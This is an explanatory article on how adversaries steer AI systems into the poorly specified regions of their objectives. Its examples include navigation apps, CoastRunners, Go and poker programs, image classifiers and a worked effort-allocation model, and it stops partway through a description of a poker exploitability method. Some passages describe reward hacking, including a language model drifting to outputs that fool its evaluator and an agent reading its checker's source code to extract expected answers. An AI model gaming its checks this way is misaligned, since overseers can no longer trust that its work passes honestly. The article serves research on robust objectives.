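# How adversaries exploit the regions where an AI system's objective was left inaccurate

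## Objectives, and why designers leave parts of them inaccurate

The objective of an AI system is the quantity that its behaviour tends to increase, whether a designer wrote it in or training put it there. Designers can rarely state exactly what they want, so they use something measurable that tracks it well in the situations they expect, and they tolerate errors in situations they expect to be rare. This is reasonable unless a person or another AI system can bring about the rare situations on purpose and exploit the errors. Researchers have documented examples in poker and Go programs, simulated robots, the models that score chatbot answers, and software that buys and sells.

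Navigation apps are an everyday example. Their *intended objective*, meaning what the designer wants the system to achieve, is to bring a driver to a destination quickly and safely. No app can measure that directly, so the app optimises a *proxy objective*, a measurable stand-in, which here is roughly the shortest expected travel time. Empty streets are usually fast, but during the Skirball Fire in Los Angeles in December 2017, some were empty because they were under evacuation orders. Police warned that apps had routed drivers into burning neighbourhoods. LAist's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017) suggested this happened because nobody had sent the apps the borders of the evacuation zone, so they may have ranked empty roads in the path of the fire highly. Police also said the apps routed drivers onto those streets because they were less crowded, according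 to Slate's *Can You Trust Navigation Apps During a Major Emergency?* (2017). Streets in the evacuation zone were in the apps' *neglected region*, the set of situations, rare in normal use, where the designer put little effort into accuracy.

In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert set out to fool Google Maps by slowly pulling a handcart with 99 phones through Berlin. CNN reported that Google Maps marked the streets as jammed. 9to5Google's *Google Maps ‘hack’ uses 99 smartphones to create virtual traffic jams* reports that Google confirmed its system takes a large number of devices in one place as proof of a jam. Weckert was the *adversary* and Google Maps the *victim*. Pulling the cart was *steering*, which means acting so that a system ends up in a situation the adversary has chosen.

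The apps went wrong in different ways in the two cities. In Los Angeles, they may have estimated travel times quite well, but travel time leaves out danger. In Berlin, avoiding jams was a fine aim, but the traffic estimate was wrong.

### What can be inaccurate

In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, a *reward function* assigns a number to what the system does, and training shifts the system's behaviour towards higher numbers. If a person writes the function by hand, the rule itself can be inaccurate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the course, not by progressing towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and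 never finished, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, collect similar cases, including a robot that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it flipped the block over instead of stacking it. Hand-written rewards for practical tasks also have faults. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight sanity checks on reward functions from published research on self-driving and found near-universal flaws.

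Much of what people want from a chatbot resists any written rule. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, a learned model that scores outputs in place of human judges. Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, set out the usual procedure. A language model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the scores imply a probability that the person prefers A:

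P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If two answers have equal scores, the model predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will prefer either one. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The model also scores answers unlike any that people compared, but training doesn't directly check those scores. Stanczak and colleagues describe such rewards as reflecting human values only within the scenarios that designers or annotators supplied. People's choices can also be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that the person judging the video thought it had grasped the object.

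A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of how well a situation will turn out. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) explains how KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, uses one. KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from that position. KataGo combines these outputs in a search through possible continuations to choose its move. It learned the estimate by playing against itself and predicting who would win.

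The stated goal in Go is exact, because the rules settle who has won, and KataGo trained on that result. The simulated wrestlers of *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) also had an exact goal. The winner of a bout received +1000, the loser −1000, and both received −1000 for a draw. (*Adversarial Policies*, by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), reports that the wrestlers' training also included some more frequent rewards at the start.) Failures in these games are therefore not evidence that anyone misdescribed winning, and they relate to objectives only indirectly. KataGo cannot calculate the true outcome of most positions, so during a game it maximises its own estimate of winning, which is a proxy with errors of its own. The wrestlers' failures are even less directly related to objectives, because during a bout the wrestlers follow a *policy*, a learned rule for choosing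 actions, and that rule can fail even though the reward used to train it was exact.

### Why a designer accepts error

Economists and lawyers have long explained why sensible people sign incomplete contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their explanation to reward functions. The ideal employment contract would be a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. Real contracts fall well short of this. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it omits what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions have gaps for similar reasons, and that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

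Their reasons differ in how much the drafter knows. They do not sort the reasons this way, but their descriptions support the answers in the last column.

| Why a contract has a gap | Counterpart in an AI objective | Is the gap a knowing choice? |
|---|---|---|
| The drafter did not think of the case | A side effect that never occurred to the designer | No |
| Working out and drafting every case costs too much | The designer declines further engineering work | Yes, though often without knowing which cases remain |
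| A court could not verify the term, or only at great expense | No known training method can implement the reward | Often known, but not freely chosen |
| The parties expect to renegotiate when they know more | The designer expects to revise the reward later | Yes |
| The parties expect a court to fill the gap | The designer leaves the gap for a third party to fill | Yes |
| Silence or vagueness gives someone an advantage | The designer withholds information so that the system generalises better | Yes, where the designer does the withholding |

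Designers also leave parts of an objective inaccurate because drafting is costly, the reason closest to the bargain described at the outset. The drafter weighs the cost of adding a clause against the loss it would prevent, which depends on how often the case will come up. Training a reward model involves the same tradeoff, because people must be paid to make each comparison. Stanczak and colleagues list high annotation costs among the obstacles to capturing what people value. A designer who stops looking for further cases knows that some remain but usually could not name them.

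When some terms of an objective cannot be enforced, a designer may have reason to make the reward inaccurate on purpose, even where it could have been accurate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from the economists Holmström and Milgrom. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. The designer of a self-driving car can fairly easily reward a fast arrival without speeding or crashing, but can hardly reward making room for other drivers. It may then be right to reward fast arrival less than the designer values it, so that the car does not neglect courtesy to arrive sooner.

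A designer may also knowingly release a system with a provisional, inaccurate reward and plan to revise it later, because use will bring better information than further thought would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard this as a natural choice for AI, but they say the difficulty is how much risk the designer takes in the meantime. Anyone who finds the inaccuracy can exploit it until the designer revises the reward.

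They also stress that a designer cannot leave gaps in a reward as safely as a drafter can leave them in a contract. Suppose a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room, and one day a vase stands in its path. If the reward mentions only boxes, the robot knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentions only boxes walks round it, because law, custom and concern for reputation supply terms that the contract omits. Inverse reward design is one attempt to provide a substitute for these safeguards, which the robot lacks. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) summarises it as inferring the intended objective from the proxy and its training context.

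The pea contract leaves out both hurricanes and rotten peas. Neither party can cause a hurricane, so the drafter can weigh that omission by how often hurricanes occur. But the seller can choose to send rotten peas, and how often that happens depends on what the seller stands to gain, so past frequency is a poor guide.

### How a system reaches a neglected region

A system can arrive in its neglected region by chance, through its own optimisation, or because another agent steers it there.

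In the vase example, something in the world changes by chance, for reasons unrelated to the system's weaknesses, so the designer's estimate of how often that happens is the right quantity to worry about.

The boat ended up in the lagoon through its own optimisation, because training reinforces whatever scores highly, even in places no ordinary player would visit. In language models, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the proxy reward and real quality usually rise together early in training. Strong optimisation then moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features of quality dominate the score. The result is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the proxy objective while failing the intended one. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that if a proxy omits something that matters, optimisation can sacrifice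 an arbitrarily large amount of it for an arbitrarily small gain in the proxy.

Steering a system into a rare situation requires a second agent with its own aims. How often the situation occurs then depends on that agent's skill, access and motive.

Real episodes mix these. The Skirball Fire was chance, but the apps' search for quick routes singled out the emptied streets. An accident can also show an adversary where to look. Weckert told CNN that the idea for the handcart came from a demonstration in Berlin, where a slow-moving crowd had unintentionally produced a phantom traffic jam. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term "accidental steering" for failures that several agents cause together when at least one of them does not anticipate the effect. Manheim distinguishes this from the case of an opponent who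 has a model of the victim and deliberately selects situations where the victim's own model performs poorly. The Berlin crowd is an example of accidental steering and the handcart is an example of deliberate selection, although both exposed the same gap.

### Steering and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the relationship between a goal and its proxy can break down. The examples below, all about basketball and height, come from *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) announcement of that work.

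- *Regressional*: choosing by an imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot stranger would probably play worse than the best player, who is 6'3".
- *Extremal*: at extreme values the proxy and the goal may be related quite differently. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal go together, but pushing on the proxy does not move the goal. Practising basketball will not make anyone taller.
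- *Adversarial*: an agent with other goals exploits the fact that someone is relying on the proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

Steering belongs to the adversarial category, which differs somewhat from the others because it is defined by who caused the collapse, not how. Manheim and Garrabrant recognize that an adversary can create extremal effects, make regressional ones worse, or intervene causally. The handcart was a causal intervention because it changed the traffic reading without changing the traffic. An opponent who leads a game program into positions unlike its training games produces an extremal effect. Identifying the mechanism helps more in finding a possible repair than classifying the failure as adversarial.

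They also give a small model of how an adversary benefits. A regulator has a goal G and a metric M = G + X, where X is the metric's error. An agent with a different goal H selects states in which the product H × X is high. Suppose that X averages zero and is unrelated to either goal. Over all possible states, the product is then uncorrelated with H, so selecting for it would not help the agent. But the regulator then picks states with high M, where X tends to be positive, and among those states a high product does go with a high H. The agent's selection helps it only because the regulator optimises afterwards, and Manheim calls the agent's choice "purely parasitic". Similarly, the cart in Berlin moved no cars itself, and any rerouting came from the app's choice of routes.

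This literature also uses "adversarial" to describe a system's own optimiser. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies the word, for instance, to an agent that reads the source code of the program checking its work in order to extract the expected answers. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) likewise counts adversaries that arise inside a system's own search. These are cases of own optimisation, and they differ from steering in practice because a designer can limit how hard a system optimises but cannot restrain an outsider in this way. Manheim observes that methods that choose a good-enough action instead of the best one can prevent accidental over-optimisation but do not defend against an exploitative agent.

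Demski and Garrabrant add that the adversarial kind is the hardest to observe early, partly because an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. They order the kinds roughly by how much optimisation power each needs to appear: regressional, causal, extremal, then adversarial. This order is plausible for adversaries that emerge within a system. It fits outsiders less well, because an outsider brings its own optimisation and can defeat a system that optimises only modestly, as Weckert did to Google Maps with a handcart of phones.

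### Evidence that the designers knew

To show that designers knowingly accepted a particular error, we need evidence that they considered it and decided to leave it. General awareness that a system has errors is too loose a standard, because every error would then count as knowingly accepted. Manheim, for example, points out that all models simplify the systems they represent, and Wang and colleagues assumed that KataGo had weak spots because perfect play in Go is computationally infeasible.

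A useful test therefore sorts each specific gap into one of three cases: the designers knew of it before anyone exploited it, they learned of it later and left it partly open, or they never knew. The evidence comes from their own papers, documentation or statements. Designers are unlikely to remain unaware of a gap once its exploitation is publicized, so "never knew" has to mean that there is no sign they knew of it before the failure or decided to live with it afterwards. Designers seldom write down the cases they have decided to ignore, so a missing record is weak evidence of ignorance. A statement written before the exploit is stronger evidence than an explanation given after it.

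OpenAI discovered that its CoastRunners objective was inaccurate when its researchers trained the agent. "We assumed the score the player earned would reflect the informal goal", it wrote. It is less clear how much Google knew about the inaccuracy in Maps. After the incident with a handcart full of phones, Google told 9to5Google that Maps could already tell cars from motorcycles in several countries, including India, Indonesia and Egypt, but had not "quite cracked traveling by wagon". Google evidently knew about the general type of error, in which a moving phone is not in a car, and had worked on it in some places. Nothing in the statement indicates that its engineers had considered a cart full of phones before February 2020. Google called the case rare and announced no specific repair.

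A more ordinary fault in Waze, another navigation app owned by Google, is a closer example of a gap that designers left open after being told about it. Residents near the Sepulveda Pass had complained for years that the app sent heavy traffic through narrow canyon roads, where it hampers emergency crews. LAist reported that a city councilman unsuccessfully asked Waze to remove some smaller streets from its routing. These complaints were about congestion, so they aren't evidence that anyone at Waze had foreseen drivers heading into a fire.

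## How an opponent changes the cost of a rare error: a worked model

The model below uses invented numbers. It illustrates how much effort a designer saves by weighting each error by how often it occurs by chance, and how much worse the result becomes when an adversary can choose the situation.

### One common region and one rare one

Suppose a designer has 100 units of effort to spend on making an objective accurate. A unit could be an hour of engineering or a batch of comparisons bought from human judges. The system spends 99.9 percent of its episodes (single runs from start to finish) in a common region and 0.1 percent in a rare one. The error in each region is 1 divided by the effort spent there, so the first few units help a great deal and later ones help less. If the designer spends *a* units on the common region and *b* on the rare one, the average error is

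0.999/a + 0.001/b, where a + b = 100

Adding a little effort to a region with probability p and effort e lowers the average error at a rate of p/e². If that rate were higher in one region than in the other, the designer could lower the average error by moving effort there, so at the best split the two rates are equal. Effort is therefore proportional to the square root of p. The square roots of 0.999 and 0.001 are about 0.9995 and 0.0316, so the designer should spend about 97 units on the common region and 3 on the rare one. The errors are then 0.010 and 0.33, and the average error is 0.011.

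The same square-root rule appears in other fields. Cohen and Shenker (2002), in *Replication Strategies in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Networks*, asked how many copies of each file a network should store if users find files by querying computers at random. Doubling the copies of a file halves the expected number of queries needed to find it, so the average search length has the same form as the average error above. They proved that the number of copies of a file should be proportional to the square root of its popularity. Storing copies in direct proportion to popularity does no better on average than storing the same number of every file. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, derived the square-root rule for security screening. Screening people in proportion to suspicion wastes effort by repeatedly stopping the same innocent people.

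Both results take the probabilities as given. Suppose an adversary can make the rare region occur in every episode. The error is then 0.33 every time, about 31 times the average the designer planned for, even though the system has not changed.

The designer could instead spend 50 units on each region, which makes the error 0.02 in both. No other split has a lower worst case, because taking effort from either region raises the error there above 0.02, and the adversary can choose that region. But the average error in ordinary use nearly doubles, from 0.011 to 0.020.

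Few adversaries succeed every time. If the adversary succeeds in 10 percent of episodes and the others follow the original distribution, the original split has an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.326 + 0.9 × 0.0106, or about 0.042 per episode. The rare region now comes up in about 10.1 percent of episodes. Applying the square-root rule to that frequency gives a split of 75 and 25 units, which reduces the expected loss to 0.016.

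| Effort on common and rare regions | Error in common region | Error in rare region | Average error, no adversary | Average error, adversary succeeds in 10% of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 and 3 (best without an adversary) | 0.010 | 0.33 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| 99.9 and 0.1 (in proportion to probability) | 0.010 | 10 | 0.020 | 1.02 |
| 75 and 25 (best at 10%) | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
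| 50 and 50 (lowest worst case) | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Protection requires little sacrifice in this example. Even an equal split of resources does better than the original split once the adversary succeeds in more than about 3 percent of episodes.

### A thousand rare regions

Designers usually face many rare situations. Suppose that 1,000 equally likely rare regions together make up the same 0.1 percent of episodes, so that each comes up once in a million episodes. Under the square-root rule, half the effort now goes to the common region and 0.05 units go to each rare one. The error is 0.02 in the common region and 20 in each rare one, and the average error is 0.04.

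An equal split gives every region about 0.1 units, and the error is then 10 everywhere. This halves the worst-case error but makes the average error in ordinary use 250 times as large. The equal split is worthwhile only if the adversary succeeds in at least about half of all episodes, whereas the threshold was 3 percent with one rare region.

A designer can compromise, but on worse terms than before. Against an adversary who succeeds in 10 percent of episodes, the best split leaves only about 9 units for the common region and spreads the other 91 over the rare ones. This lowers the average error, counting the adversary's successes, from 2.0 to 1.2, but roughly triples the average error in the episodes the adversary does not control, from 0.04 to 0.13. Because the adversary needs only one bad region, the designer has to improve all 1,000, and guarding every region can do more harm than good.

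Computer security has long faced a version of this problem. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, disputes the principle that a defender must block every possible attack. If that were true, blocking all attacks but one would be worth nothing, and defenders would have no basis for deciding which dangers to deal with first. The principle also fails to explain why most internet users ignore most security advice yet are not regularly harmed. They escape harm partly because attacks cost money, and partly because even if there were two million attackers, two billion users would outnumber them a thousand to one.

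### The cost of steering

An attacker who wants money needs the average gain from an attack to exceed its cost, and Herley argues that this cost, which includes finding suitable victims and turning access into cash, is the main limit on such attackers. Stealing bank passwords may be easy, but banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on first, and accomplices are in short supply. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) also notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but that finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

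The same reasoning changes what the designer should do. Suppose there is one rare region, the adversary's gain from reaching it equals the error there, and steering costs the adversary 0.1. The designer then only has to reduce the rare error to 0.1, which takes 10 units. This raises the average error in ordinary use by about 5 percent instead of nearly doubling it.

With 1,000 rare regions, bringing every error down to 0.1 would take 10,000 units, a hundred times the budget, so the designer may do better to make steering harder, perhaps by restricting who can interact with the system or how often. If steering cost 20 or more, no rare region would be worth reaching even under the original split.

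An adversary may also have to search for a weakness. Herley calculates that if one target in 10,000 is profitable and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to be profitable, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. But an adversary who can practise privately on a copy of the system avoids much of this burden, because failed attempts use few resources and alert nobody.

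Relying on cost alone is risky for other reasons too. Herley's argument covers people who attack for profit, so it does not apply to the artist who pulled 99 phones through Berlin. Some attacks also scale, meaning their cost grows more slowly than the number of victims. A method of steering one copy of a program may work on every identical copy, so an expensive search for that method can still be profitable. Manheim adds that susceptibility grows as people find new methods of exploitation, so a cost that deters attackers at release may not deter them later.

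### How an opponent benefits from a bad measurement

So far the model has treated error only as a loss, which leaves out how a system's own choices can turn an error into a gain for someone else. Manheim addresses this with a list of five ways other agents can cause failures in systems that optimise imperfect measures.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Agents jointly push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate | Fleets that see only their local fish stocks together cause a wider collapse |
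| Coordination failure | Agents with compatible goals clash | Scientists spend effort competing for grants that they could have spent on research |
| Adversarial optimization | An opponent selects cases that the victim's model handles badly | A chess program learns to choose the openings its opponent plays worst |
| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent supplies false evidence or hides true evidence | Someone posts false reviews to a rating system |
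| Goal co-option | An opponent controls a computer the victim runs on or relies on, and changes the victim's reward, data or output | An attacker changes some of the labels in the victim's training data |

Steering is mostly adversarial optimization, which requires no forged data or access to the victim's computer, because the situations the system handles badly are real. The opponent must know which situations those are, and Manheim mentions techniques for copying a victim's model as one way to find out.

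One of Manheim's toy models, numbered 3.1, describes adversarial optimization with a victim that wants a high true value, x, but can only see a measurement of it, X. The measurement is right on average, with normally distributed noise (the familiar bell curve):

X ~ Normal(x, σ²(y))

Here σ² is the variance, or spread, of the noise, and it depends on y, a feature of the situation. The opponent wants x to be low and can see both X and y. It selects cases where y is large and X is small, and the victim then chooses the highest X among them. If a large y means more noise, the opponent has made the victim choose among the cases where its measurements are least reliable.

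*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces a calculation by James Smith and Robert Winkler that helps illustrate the effect of noise, leaving aside the opponent's preference for a small X. Suppose ten options are all worth exactly 0, and the measurement of each has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each measurement is unbiased, but the option that looks best is usually one whose noise happened to be high, and on average it appears to be worth about 1.5. If an opponent moves the victim to a situation where the standard deviation is 5, the best-looking option appears to be worth about 7.7 on average, although it is still worth 0.

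A victim that pays what an option seems to be worth would lose that amount. When options differ in value, noise also leads to worse choices. If three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a victim that picks the highest measurement finds the best option 73 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, this falls to 42 percent, not much better than picking at random. The opponent has not changed the options or the victim's rule for choosing between them.

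Smith and Winkler propose combining each measurement with prior expectations, which pulls noisy measurements towards what was likely beforehand. In their analysis, this removes the systematic disappointment. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is hard to answer for a designer who has neglected a region, because discounting a measurement correctly requires knowing how noisy it is there, and the designer may have spent too little effort in that region to find out.

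Normal noise is also a fairly mild assumption. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how the correlation between a goal and its measure changes as selection for high measurements gets stronger. With normal noise, the correlation approaches zero, but extremely slowly. If very large errors are common enough, it can become negative among the highest-scoring options, so that further selection harms the goal. They estimate that in such cases even a measure with an overall correlation of 0.99 should not be used to pick fewer than about the top 14 percent. An opponent who can steer a system towards occasional huge errors could therefore do more damage than the normal model implies.

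### Opponents with goals of their own

Dividing effort equally among regions protects against an adversary who will exploit any of them. Real opponents usually have a particular goal, and a designer who knows it can concentrate effort on the regions that serve that goal.

If the opponent can profit in only ten of the 1,000 rare regions, the designer can give those ten 2 units each, which cuts their error from 20 to 0.5, and divide the other 80 units among the remaining regions by the square-root rule. The average error in ordinary use then rises by about a quarter, from 0.04 to 0.05. Dividing all the units equally made the average error 250 times as large and still left an error of 10 wherever the opponent went. But if the designer picks the wrong ten regions, the opponent finds an error of about 25, compared with 20 under the original split.

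*Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) finds a similar pattern in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into classes. An opponent makes small changes to a picture so that the program misclassifies it. Standard *adversarial training*, which trains a system on attacks found against it, assumes that the opponent gains from every mistake. The paper points out that this is often implausible. An online seller wants a product to look better than it is, never worse, and someone tampering with road signs gains more by making "stop" look like "yield" than by confusing two signs that hardly affect traffic.

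An alternative, *strategic training*, starts with a list of goals an opponent might have. The program then trains against whichever goal on the list would harm it most. This is the same as adversarial training if the list contains every possible goal, and the same as ordinary training if the list is empty. With a shorter list, the program loses less accuracy on unaltered pictures, provided that the opponent's real goal is on the list.

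In one experiment, the pictures showed six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle, and the opponent gained only if the program mistook an animal for a vehicle or a vehicle for an animal. The table gives the percentage of pictures that one type of network classified correctly.

| Training method | Unaltered pictures | Opponent who gains only from animal–vehicle mistakes | Opponent who gains from any mistake |
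|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Strategic | 85.1 | 73.4 | 33.4 |
| Adversarial | 79.8 | 67.4 | 45.5 |

When the designer knew the opponent's goal, the defence did about 5 points better on unaltered pictures and 6 points better under the expected attack. When the designer guessed wrong and the opponent would accept any mistake, it did 12 points worse, though both defences were far better than none.

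The benefit was smaller when the opponent wanted mistakes within a category, such as a cat classified as a dog. Strategic training scored 52.5 percent under that attack, compared with 49.6 for adversarial training, and did slightly worse on unaltered pictures. Worst-case attacks tend to produce this kind of mistake anyway, so adversarial training already defended against most of the relevant attacks. Knowing an opponent's goals therefore helps most when those goals rule out the attacks that would otherwise be easiest.

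A designer who is unsure of the opponent's goal can hedge by training mostly against the expected goal and sometimes against others. Ehrenberg and colleagues found that this reduced the harm from a wrong guess, but even the most heavily hedged version did worse against the worst alternative opponent than adversarial training did. These opponents altered pictures slightly instead of leading a system into a new situation, so the percentages are weak evidence of how much a designer would gain against steering, though the tradeoff between a narrow defence and a wrong guess applies to both.

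When agents are supposed to cooperate, training one with a worst-case partner can be useless. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a game in which two players share a reward and one of them has a move that loses both players a point, whatever the other does. A training partner rewarded only for harming the learner will always play that move, and the learner learns nothing because it has no good reply. The paper instead requires the partner to be rational, meaning that its policy must be the best reply to some policy its teammate could have played. This rules out the destructive move but still lets the partner expose weaknesses that the learner can fix. In the example, the learner ends up playing its two moves with equal probability, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 with any rational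 partner.

They also tested this in a simulated game where two agents earn rewards by collecting coins of the same colour without seeing each other's position. An agent trained with a purely harmful partner finished with a reward of 0, while one trained with a rational adversary reached 0.65. An agent trained only with a copy of itself did better in training, at 0.98, but its reward fell to 0.16 when they searched for a rational partner that would expose its weaknesses. The agent trained with a rational adversary scored 0.72 in the same test.

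## Poker programs that rounded unusual bets

In two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, an opponent can move a program into a neglected region by betting an unusual amount. For years the strongest programs rounded such bets to sizes they had prepared for. Their designers knew that rounding caused errors but kept doing it because they could not prepare for every bet. In 2015 four professional players deliberately exploited these errors.

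### A smaller game in place of poker

Each player holds two private cards, and up to five public cards appear over four rounds of betting. At each turn a player can fold (give up the pot), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. A player who faces no bet can also check (bet nothing). In the matches described here, both players started every hand with 20,000 chips. One put in a forced bet of 100, the big blind, and the other put in 50. "No-limit" means a player can bet almost any whole number of chips, up to all they have left.

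In 2015 researchers essentially solved the limit version, in which every bet has a fixed size and there are about 10^13 decision points. The no-limit version has about 10^161, which is too many for a computer to go through even once, as Brown and Sandholm note in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*.

Solving a game like this means finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. When one player's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average against any opponent, provided the players alternate seats.

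Designers therefore solved a smaller game and used its solution to play the real one. To shrink the game, they included only a few bet sizes, usually fractions or multiples of the pot. They also grouped similar cards and gave each group a single strategy, so a king-high flush and a queen-high flush might count as the same hand. For the final betting round, Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus sorted 2.4 billion combinations of cards into 1.25 million groups.

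The program then played the small game against itself. For each action at each decision point, it kept a running total, called *regret*, of how much better that action would have done than its actual play. It chose actions with higher regret more often. Over many games, its average strategy approached an equilibrium of the small game.

The intended objective was to win chips at real poker, which the rules define exactly. The proxy objective was to win chips in the small game, which differs from real poker wherever the designers left out a bet or grouped different cards together. They took most of the bet sizes on Libratus's list from those that earlier top programs had used most often, so the list was most accurate for ordinary play.

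### How a program rounds a bet

Claudico was an earlier program from Carnegie Mellon University, built by Noam Brown, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives its rounding rule. If the opponent bets x, measured as a fraction of the pot, and the nearest listed sizes are A below and B above, the program treats the bet as A with probability

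f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and otherwise treats it as B. Suppose the opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, and the nearest listed actions are a check and a bet of a quarter of the pot. Then x = 0.2, A = 0 and B = 0.25, so

f(0.2) = (0.05 × 1) / (0.25 × 1.2) = 1/6

Five times in six, Claudico responds as if the bet had been 125 chips. Otherwise, it responds as if the opponent had checked, using a strategy for a hand in which the 100 chips never went into the pot.

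Ganzfried and Sandholm had published this rule in 2013. They derived it from simplified poker games that they could solve exactly, and showed that in those games it made a program less exploitable than earlier rounding rules did. *Exploitability* is how much a strategy loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with perfect play. The designers had therefore measured what a hostile opponent could gain from the gap two years before Claudico played the professionals.

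### Claudico against four professionals

Claudico played 80,000 hands against Dong Kim, Jason Les, Bjorn Li and Doug Polk in Pittsburgh in April and May 2015, and lost by 732,713 chips, or about 0.09 big blinds per hand. The organisers reduced the role of luck by dealing the same cards twice with the sides reversed, but the result was still statistically significant only at the 90 percent level, not at 95.

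Ganzfried describes two hands in which rounding led to a serious mistake. In the first, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before any public cards appeared, after putting about half its chips in the pot. It needed roughly a 25 percent chance of winning to justify a call, and had about 33 percent against its opponent's pair of nines. Claudico had rounded the opponent's raise down, so it was following a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000 chips, when it had put in close to 10,000.

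In the second hand, the opponent made a raise slightly below the smallest listed size. Claudico treated the raise as a call, which its rule did only about 3 percent of the time in that situation, and underestimated the pot from then on. After putting in about three quarters of its chips, it folded strong cards when the opponent bet everything. Polk later reviewed the logs of both hands with the designers and agreed that each fold would have been reasonable if the pot had been the size Claudico's strategy assumed.

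Researchers call this the *off-tree problem* because the opponent's bet is outside the tree of possibilities that the program has solved. A better rounding rule cannot remove the problem, since any list of bet sizes short enough to make the game solvable leaves gaps between them. Ganzfried mentions that some University of Alberta programs made an extra bet to bring the pot back to a size their solution covered, but they would otherwise have avoided that bet.

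The professionals chose odd bet sizes on purpose. In Pempus's interview *Jason Les* (2015), Les says the team used "weird bet sizes all over the place" once they had found what confused Claudico. He says the program had strategies for only certain bet sizes and rounded anything in between, and that this was one of the weaknesses the team exploited. Claudico did not adjust to its opponents, so they could repeat whatever worked. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they had also been able to study its predecessor, Tartanian7, before the match. None of this establishes that the raises in Ganzfried's two hands were deliberate probes.

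The team also exploited Claudico's bluffs. The program sometimes bluffed with all its chips without properly considering how its own cards affected what the opponent could hold. A player who holds the ace of spades knows that nobody else has the best spade flush, and Les used such cards to recognise bluffs. The match result therefore can't be attributed to rounding alone, although Ganzfried had the impression that Polk considered rounding Claudico's biggest weakness.

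The designers had little warning from normal testing of how much these errors would matter. They had tried their programs only against other programs, which mostly followed fixed strategies and did not look for gaps. Tartanian7 had beaten every rival in the 2014 computer poker competition. A 3 percent chance of misreading a raise matters little against an opponent who rarely makes that raise, but Ganzfried writes that such mistakes become a significant liability against people who know about them and try to trigger them.

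### Measuring what an ideal opponent could win

No one can compute exploitability exactly in full no-limit poker, because the best possible opponent's strategy is as hard to find as a solution to the game. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, therefore built an opponent called *local best response*, which looks only one action ahead. It plays legal poker, so the best possible opponent would win at least as much, and its winnings are a lower bound on exploitability. It works as follows:

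1. At the start of a hand, it assigns equal probability to every pair of private cards the program could hold.
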